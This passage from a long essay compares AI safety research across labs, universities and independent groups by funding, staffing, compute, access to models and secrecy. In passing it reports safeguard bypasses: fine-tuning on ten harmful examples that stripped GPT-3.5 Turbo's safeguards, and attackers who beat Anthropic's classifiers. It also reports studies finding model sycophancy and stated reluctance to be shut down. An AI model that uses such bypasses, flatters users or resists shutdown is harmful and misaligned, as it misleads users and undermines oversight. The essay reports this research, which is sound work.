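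Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that about a third of the money was for running Constellation, a shared office for people working on AI safety. That leaves about $13 million for everything else. He also said that most of the value Redwood expected to produce depended on doing more research per dollar than it had so far. He agreed with a commenter that the injury filter should be compared with earlier work on training models against human attackers. A Meta model from that work had seemed much easier to fool than Redwood's, but it was the only Meta model he had tried.

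Thomas's correction about the money is fair, and anyone calculating cost per paper should use the smaller figure. In arguing about future productivity, though, he doesn't answer the complaint about past output, and he partly concedes it. The critics' objection to changes of direction is weaker. Redwood left the injury task mainly because the team expected to learn faster from simpler tasks, on which it planned to continue adversarial training.

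A few months later, the same critics wrote that Conjecture's published research was weak for a company of its size, and they questioned its leaders' judgement. By then Conjecture had moved from interpretability to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI systems that reason in steps people can follow, so much of the criticism concerned work it had already stopped.

### How independent the work was

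Redwood chose its own question for the injury project, but other organisations supplied nearly all the models. The classifier was a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, the generator came from EleutherAI, and the paraphrases came from OpenAI's GPT-3. The circuit study depended on OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2. If labs had published no weights, the independent groups would have had to rely on EleutherAI's models, which ran on chips from companies with their own interests. In a history of its second year, EleutherAI records that CoreWeave and a partner were selling access to GPT-NeoX-20B a week before the weights were released.

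Researchers also moved and collaborated between labs, universities and independent groups. Ziegler had led OpenAI's first experiments with human feedback on language models before he worked at Redwood, and Steinhardt worked on the circuit study while he was a professor at Berkeley. John Schulman of OpenAI commented on a draft of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. None of this gave a lab control over the results, but it means "independent" describes who employed the researchers more than where their ideas and tools came from.

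The size of the available models also limited what these groups could study. In Pythia, the link between how often a term appeared in training and how accurately a model answered questions about it emerged only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and only after 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A study of only the smaller models would have found hardly any link. In 2022, asking a model to reason step by step helped mainly in models of around 100 billion parameters, far larger than anything EleutherAI had released. By 2025, however, developers had taught open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters to reason at length.

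### What held on larger models

The circuit explanation has held up on somewhat larger models. A 2024 study by Curt Tigges and colleagues, including EleutherAI's Stella Biderman, followed this and other simple tasks through Pythia's training in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads performing a particular function sometimes changed during training, but the overall method stayed the same. Even the largest of these models is tiny by 2026 standards, and researchers continue to use the original model, GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studied the roughly one in five prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

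The circuit's fame has made it less useful for testing AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5 could describe the circuit from memory, so a system that appears to discover it may only be recalling the paper. GPT-5 also wrongly credited the independent group's work to Anthropic, though a single error doesn't establish a pattern.

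Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a separate project, tests the idea behind Redwood's filter more closely. Anthropic used classifiers to block Claude 3.5 Sonnet from helping with dangerous weapons. In automated tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and four people got past all eight of its levels within a week. As in Redwood's experiment, the filter stopped most failures with little downside, but determined attackers still found more.

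## Staff, money, compute and access to models

Anthropic tested its classifiers on a commercial model it owned, an option Redwood never had. A comparison of labs, universities and independent groups has to account for this difference in access, as well as differences in staff and money. Public figures for both are rough, especially for the labs.

### Staff

The most detailed public headcount dates from 2022. Its compiler read organisations' staff pages, asked some of the people who worked there, and counted the authors of safety papers at DeepMind and OpenAI. The result was 277 full-time technical researchers. Sorting the organisations by setting gives these totals:

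| Setting | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Labs (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic) | 55 | 15–150 |
| University groups | 68 | 26–133 |
| Independent organisations | 74 | 43–125 |
| Others, including lone researchers, trainees and students | 80 | 15–150 |

On these figures the labs employed about a fifth of the researchers, but the ranges overlap too much to rank the settings. The list left out Google Brain and probably undercounted university researchers. When the compiler repeated the count in 2025 and found about 600 technical researchers, an academic objected that many university safety researchers don't belong to a self-described safety organisation.

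Estimates for earlier years are about 30 people in 2017, about 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. Some of the increase to 277 in 2022 is real growth, but the 2022 count also covered more organisations and included the 80 people in the last row.

### Grants and budgets

Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, and became the field's largest donor. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts its spending on AI safety at about $46 million in 2023 and $336 million in total. The money went to all three settings:

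| Recipient | Setting | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lab | $30 million, from 2017 |
| CHAI | University | More than $17.1 million by mid-2022 |
| MIRI | Independent | More than $14.7 million by mid-2022 |
| FHI | University | $13.4 million over three years, awarded in 2018, partly for other subjects |
| Redwood Research | Independent | $9.4 million in one grant |
| Center for AI Safety | Independent | $4.0 million in 2023 |
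| EleutherAI | Independent | $2.6 million in 2023, for interpretability |
| Stanford | University | $1.5 million in 2021 |

The Redwood and Stanford figures come from Open Philanthropy's grant records, which list what the foundation promised, not what the recipient spent that year. CHAI received $11 million in 2021 to last five years and spent about $1.25 million that year, so treating the grant as its 2021 budget would overstate its spending by a factor of about nine.

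Other donors mattered more to small projects. The median AI safety grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was $25,000, compared with $257,000 for Open Philanthropy. In May 2021, the fund's grants included $60,000 for Adam Shimi, who had just finished a doctorate on distributed computing, to do a year of independent alignment research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million for AI safety in 2023.

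Some groups outside the labs reported their spending to a donor who reviewed the field each year. For 2020, MIRI reported about $7.5 million, CHAI $1.65 million and Ought $1.2 million. FHI couldn't share its figures in 2021 because its university had frozen its fundraising. The donor's reviews gave no safety budgets for OpenAI or DeepMind.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* had to estimate the labs' spending indirectly, by multiplying the guessed size of each company's safety team by a typical salary and doubling the result to cover other costs. The estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million, including a few million for Conjecture, which was independent of the labs. The estimate for universities is even less certain. It was about $1 million a year, excluding money from the effective altruist donors who funded most academic alignment groups, with a range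 of $220,000 to $64 million depending on how much neighbouring research counts. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation added about $10 million, the first half of a two-year programme, a quarter of which Open Philanthropy funded.

### Why output per dollar is weak evidence

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found 80 papers from three labs in 31 months, or about 31 a year. Dividing the estimated $32 million by 31 gives roughly $1 million per paper, with a range of $0.6 million to $1.7 million. A larger difficulty is deciding how much of the cost of the models to include. Suppose a lab spends $90 million training a model that it sells to customers and its safety team also studies. The figure stays at $1 million per paper if the safety team bears none of that cost, but rises to $1.3 million if it bears a tenth and $3.9 million if it bears all of it. Accountants have no correct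 way to divide a cost between two uses when the company would have paid it for one of them anyway.

A lab's public promises are a poor guide to its budget. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power.

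Dividing spending by output can also make a small group look more efficient than it is. AI Safety Camp spent $29,665 in 2021, when its participants released the first version of the CoinRun study of misplaced goals. The camp looks like one of the best bargains in the field because it paid for only a small part of the work. Universities and other employers supported most of the researchers, and OpenAI had already built the game. MIRI looks inefficient by the same calculation because it spent several times as much as CHAI and kept most of its results private, but neither figure is a good measure of how well the money was spent.

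### What each level of access allows

For some experiments, permission to inspect the model matters more than money. A researcher with the least access can only send a model text and read its reply. OpenAI sold this kind of access to GPT-3 from June 2020, at first only to applicants it approved. It was enough for *TruthfulQA* (2021), in which Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans of FHI and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI asked models questions that invite common misconceptions. The larger models generally gave more false answers, apparently because they had learned popular mistakes more thoroughly.

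Output probabilities show how close a model came to answering differently. Two prompts may both produce "yes", one with a probability of 55% and the other with 99%. Someone who sees only the text would have to ask each question many times to notice the difference. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, mostly at Berkeley, used GPT-3's probabilities to compare its confidence with its accuracy on exam questions, and found gaps of up to 24 percentage points in some subjects. Companies can also reduce this kind of access, as OpenAI did when it began selling its chat models to developers in March 2023 without the probabilities. It restored them only in December.

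Fine-tuning lets a customer train the model further on chosen examples, although the company still holds the weights. OpenAI offered this for GPT-3 from 2021 and for GPT-3.5 Turbo from August 2023. That October, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford reported that training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. They could not have discovered this by only prompting the model.

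Independent groups and universities could run experiments on circuits and attack strings in open models because they had access to the models' weights and activations. Anyone could get this access for GPT-2 from 2019, for a 20-billion-parameter model from February 2022 and for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from July 2023. For GPT-4 and Claude, only the companies that developed them and people those companies chose had such access.

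Checkpoints and training data let researchers investigate when a behaviour appeared and which text caused it. Anthropic had both for its own models when it studied induction heads in 2022, and outsiders got comparable checkpoints and data when Pythia was released in April 2023.

In these years, researchers outside the labs generally could not study the internals of the strongest models. In 2022, a university group could prompt GPT-3 but could examine the internals of only much smaller models, while a lab's staff could do both with the same model. This gave labs an advantage even when an outside group had the better idea.

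### A study that outsiders could not repeat

In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, with collaborators at MIRI and the data company Surge AI, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Writing good test questions by hand is slow, so they used language models to produce 154 sets of them. One model wrote questions about a given trait, such as willingness to be shut down, and another filtered out the poor ones. Human workers checked samples and mostly agreed with the labels.

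Perez and colleagues put these questions to models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and at several stages of training with human feedback. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinion back to them, a tendency called sycophancy. When users gave a short biography that revealed their views on philosophy or language research, the largest models agreed with them more than 90% of the time. More training with human feedback made models more likely to say that they didn't want to be shut down. These were mostly multiple-choice answers, so they don't show how a model would act if it faced shutdown.

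An outside group could have written the questions but couldn't have compared one family of large models at different sizes and stages of human-feedback training, because no company had released such a family. Anthropic did publish the question sets, and in August 2023 nostalgebraist, who had written the logit lens post, tried the sycophancy questions on OpenAI's models using output probabilities. OpenAI's base models, which had no training with human feedback, showed little or no sycophancy at any size, whereas Anthropic's had shown it strongly. Two of OpenAI's later models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did show it. The difference between the two companies' results could have come from the training data or from how the models handled the format of the questions, but only someone with access to Anthropic's models could have found out.

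### The cost of training a model

Outsiders could in principle have trained a family of large models themselves. A standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. Pythia's largest model has 12 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

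$$C \approx 6 \times (12 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{22}$$

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimates that training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, roughly 900 times as many. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check the estimate, but even with a large error, the gap would still be several hundredfold.

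If a graphics processor sustains $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, the Pythia run would cost a little under $100,000 and the GPT-4 run about $90 million. The real Pythia run took about 50% more processor hours than this calculation implies, which raises its cost to nearly $150,000. A well-funded university group could afford that. No alignment group outside the labs could have spent $90 million on one training run, since that is about twice what Open Philanthropy spent on all of AI safety in 2023.

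Fine-tuning the same 12-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about $7 \times 10^{17}$ operations, 30,000 times fewer than training it from scratch, and one processor could do it in under two hours. The cost of computing therefore prevented outsiders from making frontier models, but the obstacle to studying one was often getting the owner's permission.

### The compute divide

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and identified those that used the most compute for their time. University teams built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. In NeurIPS 2021 papers, teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as academic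 teams did.

Academics adapted by studying the models that companies released. The number of NeurIPS papers investigating Google's BERT or its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65. These models gave universities plenty of material, but companies influenced what academics studied by deciding which models to release.

Some of the difference in hardware reflects choice. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic research is more varied and often doesn't need much computing, while companies concentrate on products that do. Across 25 machine learning topics, there were fewer purely academic papers in those where abstracts mentioned computing more often, but the correlation doesn't establish whether academics were priced out or preferred other questions. Much of CHAI's theory would have gained little from a bigger cluster. Lack of money is also only part of the explanation.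 Large training runs need engineers who specialise in keeping thousands of chips working together, and a doctoral student usually works alone or in a small team.

Resources also varied among universities. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that after 2012 large companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while less prestigious universities lost ground. Much of the best-known academic alignment work took place at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and Oxford, which were all in the group that gained.

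The companies recruited researchers as well as buying chips. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) reported that about 70% of new AI doctorates in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A lab's research record therefore partly reflects training that universities had paid for.

### Is text enough for an audit?

Access also determines how far outsiders can check a lab's claims about its own models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that an auditor who sees only a model's output may miss failures that closer inspection would find. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training merely hides, and internal activations may show that the model's stated reasons aren't the real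 ones. The paper also argued that auditors should see documents about how the company trained and tested the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more favourable case for output-only access, arguing that it lets an auditor test the actual system people will use, works whatever the system's internal design, and carries fewer risks than handing over the weights. The paper treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so it doesn't contradict Casper's group. Passing an output-only test is reassuring only if the auditor could have detected a problem that way.

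In an early audit before GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI let ARC test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC's preliminary tests found that it couldn't do so effectively. But according to OpenAI, ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. A model trained for the task might have done better, so the result was weaker evidence than ARC could have produced with fuller access.

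The labs' main objection to wider access is security. Anyone who copies a model's weights can use the model without restrictions or sell it to a competitor. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Even limited access can reveal parts of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's ordinary paid service, for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

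Auditors don't need their own copies of a model, and LLaMA's leak is a strong argument against sending copies out. Casper and colleagues suggested that companies could let auditors run experiments remotely or on company premises, under contracts with penalties for misuse. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US government-funded project at Northeastern University, shows that remote access is practical. Researchers send it an experiment on the activations of a large open model and get back the measurements. A company could run a similar service for a closed model, although it would have to limit what users could extract, and a competitor's staff might still learn a good deal about the model's design.

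### Access programmes, shared clusters and the position in 2026

Companies and donors have reduced the gap between labs and outside researchers for smaller experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic give approved researchers credit to use their models, and in December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside work on alignment. These programmes help pay for querying a model, but credit doesn't include access to the weights, and the company chooses who receives it.

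The Center for AI Safety gave safety researchers more freedom in 2023, when it began offering them free use of a shared cluster of 256 powerful graphics processors. At the speed assumed earlier, the whole cluster could train Pythia's largest model in about eight days but would need about 20 years to train GPT-4. It is therefore useful for work on open models but can't replace a lab's equipment.

Governments have built larger shared resources. The United States started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and Britain's Isambard-AI, with 5,448 newer processors, opened fully in 2025. If each of these processors ran about three times as fast as those in the earlier calculation, the whole machine could match GPT-4's training run in three or four months. But it has many other users, and by 2025 the labs had moved on to larger models. Besiroglu and colleagues had recommended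 reserving some public computing for work companies are likely to neglect, including interpretability and safety, because academics could otherwise use the extra computing just to produce more capable models.

Open models have improved more than access to closed ones. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with downloadable weights since GPT-2, and as of 2026 outsiders can download several models stronger than the original GPT-4. With open reasoning models, they can run experiments that nobody outside a lab could have run in 2023. The leading labs still withhold the weights of their strongest models, but government institutes and a few independent testers examine some of those models before release under agreements with the companies.

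Information about how people use the models remains the hardest to get. According to Strauss and colleagues, only the companies have records of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning data and internal test results. Open weights don't include any of this. Strauss and colleagues proposed that companies give researchers structured access to such records, with legal protection for companies that take part. They found existing academic partnerships too restrictive, partly because the company often has to approve results before publication.

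## Unpublished and confidential research

Counts of papers and posts leave out research that an organisation finished but did not publish. Labs had commercial reasons to keep research private, but MIRI, a non-profit, also adopted a general policy of secrecy, more than four years before OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4.

### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 MIRI announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most of its results would stay internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, the executive director, gave several reasons, including that writing for outsiders took time away from research and that he thought few outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James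 Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

Soares also feared that a better understanding of alignment might help people build more capable AI. Interval arithmetic carries little risk of this kind, because it tracks the possible rounding error in a calculation without making the calculation faster. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares couldn't tell in advance which of the two MIRI's results would resemble. Researchers with this worry had begun to shy away from ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed not to share anything outside the group.

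He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and researchers elsewhere would have less to build on. He still expected it to speed up MIRI's research overall. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the policy seemed useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences.

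Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the closed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI had been looking for a way to build AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network through many small adjustments. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong, and some of his colleagues still hoped to rescue the work. Because MIRI had not released the technical details, outsiders couldn't help answer this question or learn which approaches to avoid. The project might have failed even without the secrecy, since the theory MIRI did publish has also had little effect on how people train AI systems.

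### Conjecture's rules for secrets

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out a more detailed system. An infohazard is information that can cause harm if it spreads, and the company applied the term to anything that might speed up the development of human-level AI. Staff had to label each project secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, and staff could discuss a private one with chosen groups, such as Redwood Research.

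Conjecture justified the short lists of names by calculating the risk of a leak. If each of $n$ people keeps every secret with probability $p$, and they leak independently, the chance that nobody leaks is $p^n$. With $p = 0.95$, that is about 77% for five people and 21% for thirty. Any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as a secret. All members of a private project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree before it became public. The company was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, among others, as trusted outsiders.

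Two of the rules would make Conjecture's work hard to reconstruct. Staff were to discuss secret and private projects in person and avoid writing about them where possible. Ideally, only people who needed to know would learn how many secret projects existed. The policy still allowed publication, and five months later Conjecture published its early results on sparse autoencoders.

### What the labs withheld

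When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training data and the training method. According to an article from *The Verge* carried on downes.ca, OpenAI attributed this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason, and that safety would become an important reason for secrecy as models grew more capable.

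OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks and how it had tested for them. Alignment researchers learned a good deal from it about the model's behaviour, but little about what had produced that behaviour. If they saw GPT-4 refuse a dangerous request, they couldn't tell how much the refusal depended on the choice of training text and how much on later training with human feedback.

In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. This policy is hard to apply to methods such as learning from human feedback, which Anthropic counted as alignment research but which also made its products more useful.

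Google's restrictions were more plainly commercial. In 2023 the *Washington Post* learned that Google would let researchers release AI papers only after it had used the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported further restrictions at Google DeepMind, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), they described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead. Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look bad and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for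 competitive advantage*. These accounts come from unnamed people and don't include how many papers were involved or how many concerned alignment.

*DeepMind Tightens Research Publication* (2025), from the investment site FMP, adds that important papers faced a six-month embargo. Such a delay can look like a fall in output. If a lab finishes 40 papers a year at a steady rate and starts holding all of them for six months, only 20 will appear in the first year and 40 in each year after that. Rules reported in 2025 probably can't explain gaps in the record for 2016 to 2023, but Google's 2023 rule could have delayed or prevented the publication of some papers that year.

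### Why the reasons matter

The effect on the published record depends on why an organisation withheld its work:

| Reason | Where it appears | Work most likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | OpenAI on GPT-4; Google in 2023 and 2025 | Methods that improve products, including some alignment methods |
| Security | OpenAI's 2018 charter, which predicted less publishing | Attacks on models and defences against them |
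| Fear of speeding up AI | MIRI, Conjecture, Anthropic | Theory and training methods that might raise capabilities |
| Cost of writing | MIRI | Rough ideas, small results and failed experiments |

An organisation usually has several of these reasons at once and an incentive to stress the most respectable one. Its later behaviour can help show which ones mattered. If it mainly feared competitors, it should be willing to release a method once they have caught up. If it feared attackers, it could still share its defences with vetted researchers, and if it only lacked time, it could share rough notes. MIRI had no product, so commercial advantage is an unlikely motive. Soares cited both the effort of writing and the fear of advancing AI capabilities, and either would have been enough to keep much of the work private.

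### Estimating total output from the share published

If a group published $P$ pieces of work, and these were a share $s$ of everything it completed, its total output was

$$N = \frac{P}{s}$$

Allowing for the share can reverse a ranking:

| | Papers published | Share published | Work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 50% | 80 |
| Group B | 30 | 30% | 100 |

Group B published three-quarters as many papers as Group A, so it completed more work if the share of its work that it published was less than three-quarters of A's share. If A published 50% of its work, the two groups completed the same amount when B published 37.5%. If all we know is that B published between 20% and 50% of its work, its total could be anywhere from 60 to 150, which is too wide a range to tell which group completed more.

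To apply the formula to real institutions, a compiler would need a list of the work each one completed each year, including failures. The compiler would also need a common rule for what counts as one piece of work, because a paper may report five experiments while an unpublished project may consist of one abandoned proof. Work that an organisation had suppressed would also have to be separated from work it was still writing up.

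MIRI told donors in 2019 that most of its work wasn't public-facing, but "most" could mean 55% or 95%. If MIRI had published ten pieces of work in a year, those figures would imply totals of about 22 and 200. Even with an accurate share, the formula gives only the amount of hidden work, not its value. Unpublished projects may be worse than published ones, because researchers tend not to write up failures, or better, because a company has more reason to guard a method that works. MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so nobody can judge the hidden part by reading the public part.

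Medicine has a partial solution. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish clinical trials that researchers didn't register in advance, so anyone can look up trials that started but were never published. Alignment groups could do something similar by giving the title and starting date of each project to a trusted outsider, who would publish yearly totals. This would reveal little about the research itself, but Conjecture's rules still wouldn't have allowed it.

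### Guessing at hidden work from incentives

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams tried to allow for unpublished work by asking whether research on each of 11 topics would improve a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They left out the values of the companies' leaders and staff because they couldn't tell how those would affect the choice of topic.

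If a topic has few papers, companies have probably neglected it when they have little to gain from it, but may have unpublished research on it when they have a lot to gain. Delaney's team thought companies would want to make their models more honest, for example, but might not publish methods that also made the models more useful. They considered robustness the topic most likely to have unpublished research, since a paper on how to defend a model can help people attack it, and thought interpretability was relatively safe to publish. They also mentioned that companies might want to keep results from foreign governments, or might not bother to write a paper.

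Several of their own cases show that the inference is unreliable. For example, they found no company papers on the safety of interacting AI systems, a topic for which companies had mixed incentives. But DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, and other relevant work. The search missed this work for reasons such as titles without the right keywords, so the apparent gap was not due to neglect or secrecy.

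Interpretability was the second most common topic in the team's collection, although they thought most customers would hardly notice it and its commercial benefits were indirect. Most of the papers came from Anthropic, and the team suggested that the company's history and values, which they had left out of their analysis, might be the explanation.

They also expected companies to avoid building deliberately misaligned models for study, because such work could alarm the public and cause legal trouble. They recognised that Anthropic had pioneered this research and might continue it. In 2025, Anthropic published a study of a model with a concealed goal and a study of reward hacking. A forecast based on companies' general incentives would have been wrong about Anthropic, which was doing the most prominent work.

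The inference is also logically weak because a company's reasons to do research differ from its reasons to hide it. A company that wants a better reputation among researchers usually has to publish, so that motive is a poor reason to expect hidden work. The usefulness of research is a better reason, since a company can profit from a method while concealing it. The effect of legal risk is less clear. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if its own experiments had revealed a danger. That might persuade managers to forbid the experiments or to keep the results quiet, and an outsider who sees no papers can't tell which happened.

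A proper test would require researchers to predict which topics the hidden work covers before seeing it, then check their predictions against papers released late, court documents and the accounts of former staff. The *Financial Times* report is a weak first check. Work on the weaknesses of models overlaps with robustness, as Delaney's team would have predicted. But the scientists said DeepMind was protecting its commercial position, whereas the team had expected companies to worry about attackers.

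### What former employees can say

Former staff could fill many of these gaps, but some have signed agreements that limit what they may say. A confidentiality agreement covers information, such as the results of an unpublished experiment, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it relies only on public facts. Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated its infohazard policy, and would dismiss anyone who deliberately broke the policy.

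In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and not to reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the clause on cancelling equity and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Later that month the company told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual. It also said it would drop those terms from its standard exit documents.

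The change didn't free anyone to disclose confidential research. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements still prevented them from raising concerns publicly. In July, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the company, like OpenAI, had included non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people with safety concerns.

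Such clauses make public testimony about a lab too favourable. Suppose that ten people leave a lab, five with a good opinion of its safety research and five with a bad one, and that four of the critics have signed. The public hears five favourable accounts and one critical one, so 83% of the testimony is favourable although only 50% of those who left had a good opinion. If the agreements are secret, readers don't know to correct for this. Anyone using interviews that former OpenAI staff gave before May 2024 should therefore try to interview the same people again. It would also help to ask what they had signed and whether they still owned shares, since shareholders have a financial reason to be discreet even without a contract.

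### Research that others could use

A lab may discover a better way to detect attacks and install it in its own chatbot. The discovery makes the chatbot's users safer and should count among its researchers' achievements. But researchers elsewhere can't apply the method to other models or look for its flaws, so it adds nothing to the field until the lab shares it or somebody else finds it. In the earlier example, Group B completed more work than Group A, 100 pieces to 80, but gave other researchers less to use, 30 pieces to 40. A comparison of the groups' productivity should count all completed work, and a comparison of their contributions to the field should count only the work that other researchers can use.

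Publishing isn't always better for safety. Attackers can read a paper about a defence as easily as other developers can, although outside researchers may also find a flaw in the defence before an attacker does. Organisations can share such work privately as a compromise, and MIRI wanted to keep the option of giving particular findings to other closed research groups. Work shared this way has some value to the field, but it won't appear in any count of papers.

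Delaying publication holds back other research even when the results eventually come out. Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on a result and the more likely they were to duplicate it. A group that spends two years rediscovering a result loses two years of work on other problems. Researchers who change jobs can shorten the delay by taking their general knowledge with them, even if they keep their former employer's secrets, but companies can slow this too. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that kept some departing DeepMind staff out of the industry for up to a year.

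## Whether the institution caused the progress

Even a complete record of each institution's published and unpublished work would not show whether the institution caused the progress. That depends on what the same researchers would have produced elsewhere and what the institution would have produced without them, and nobody observed either. A researcher at a lab might have done the same work at a university, and the lab might have hired someone nearly as good instead. In that case, neither would have added much to the other's output, even if they did excellent work together.

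Suppose that a researcher would produce $Y(L)$ at a lab and $Y(U)$ at a university. The observed gap between the average lab researcher and the average university researcher has two parts:

$$E[Y(L)\mid \text{lab}] - E[Y(U)\mid \text{univ.}] = \underbrace{E[Y(L)-Y(U)\mid \text{lab}]}_{\text{effect of the lab}} + \underbrace{E[Y(U)\mid \text{lab}] - E[Y(U)\mid \text{univ.}]}_{\text{selection}}$$

Selection is the part of the gap between lab and university researchers that would remain if the lab's staff worked at universities too. If lab researchers average six useful results each and university researchers average three, the gap is three. If the lab's staff would have averaged five at a university, selection accounts for two of the three and the lab for one. If they would have averaged three, the lab accounts for the whole gap. The observed averages are the same in both cases, so they can't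 be used to separate the lab's effect from selection.

### Other explanations for a gap

Rohin Shah's move to CHAI is an example of selection. He began his doctorate at Berkeley in program synthesis (getting computers to write programs). According to the podcast Machine Ethics, he became convinced that building safe AI was important, so he moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year. CHAI may have made him much better at alignment research, but he was interested in it before he joined. If CHAI hadn't existed, he might have looked for another way into the field.

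A shared funder can make research output in different settings rise and fall together. Open Philanthropy supported both CHAI and Redwood Research, and gave CHAI a large five-year grant in 2021, the year Redwood started. If both groups had published more in 2022, Open Philanthropy's money could explain the increase even if neither group had influenced the other. A shared funder can also hide real differences between settings by paying for the same topics in all of them.

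Collaboration and shared data make it hard to find a group that the labs did not affect. The 2023 paper on gibberish strings that defeat chatbots' safeguards had authors at the Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind, so it belongs to all three settings. Direct Preference Optimization came from Stanford alone, but it relied on human comparisons released by OpenAI and Anthropic, so it too would have been different without the labs.

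Good work can also lead to a job at a lab, which reverses the expected cause and effect. Collin Burns ran his experiment on latent knowledge at Berkeley before he joined OpenAI, and the well-known result may have been why OpenAI wanted him. Anyone who later looked at OpenAI's staff could wrongly credit the lab with that result. Cunningham's move to Anthropic after his work on sparse autoencoders fits the same pattern.

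### Three careers

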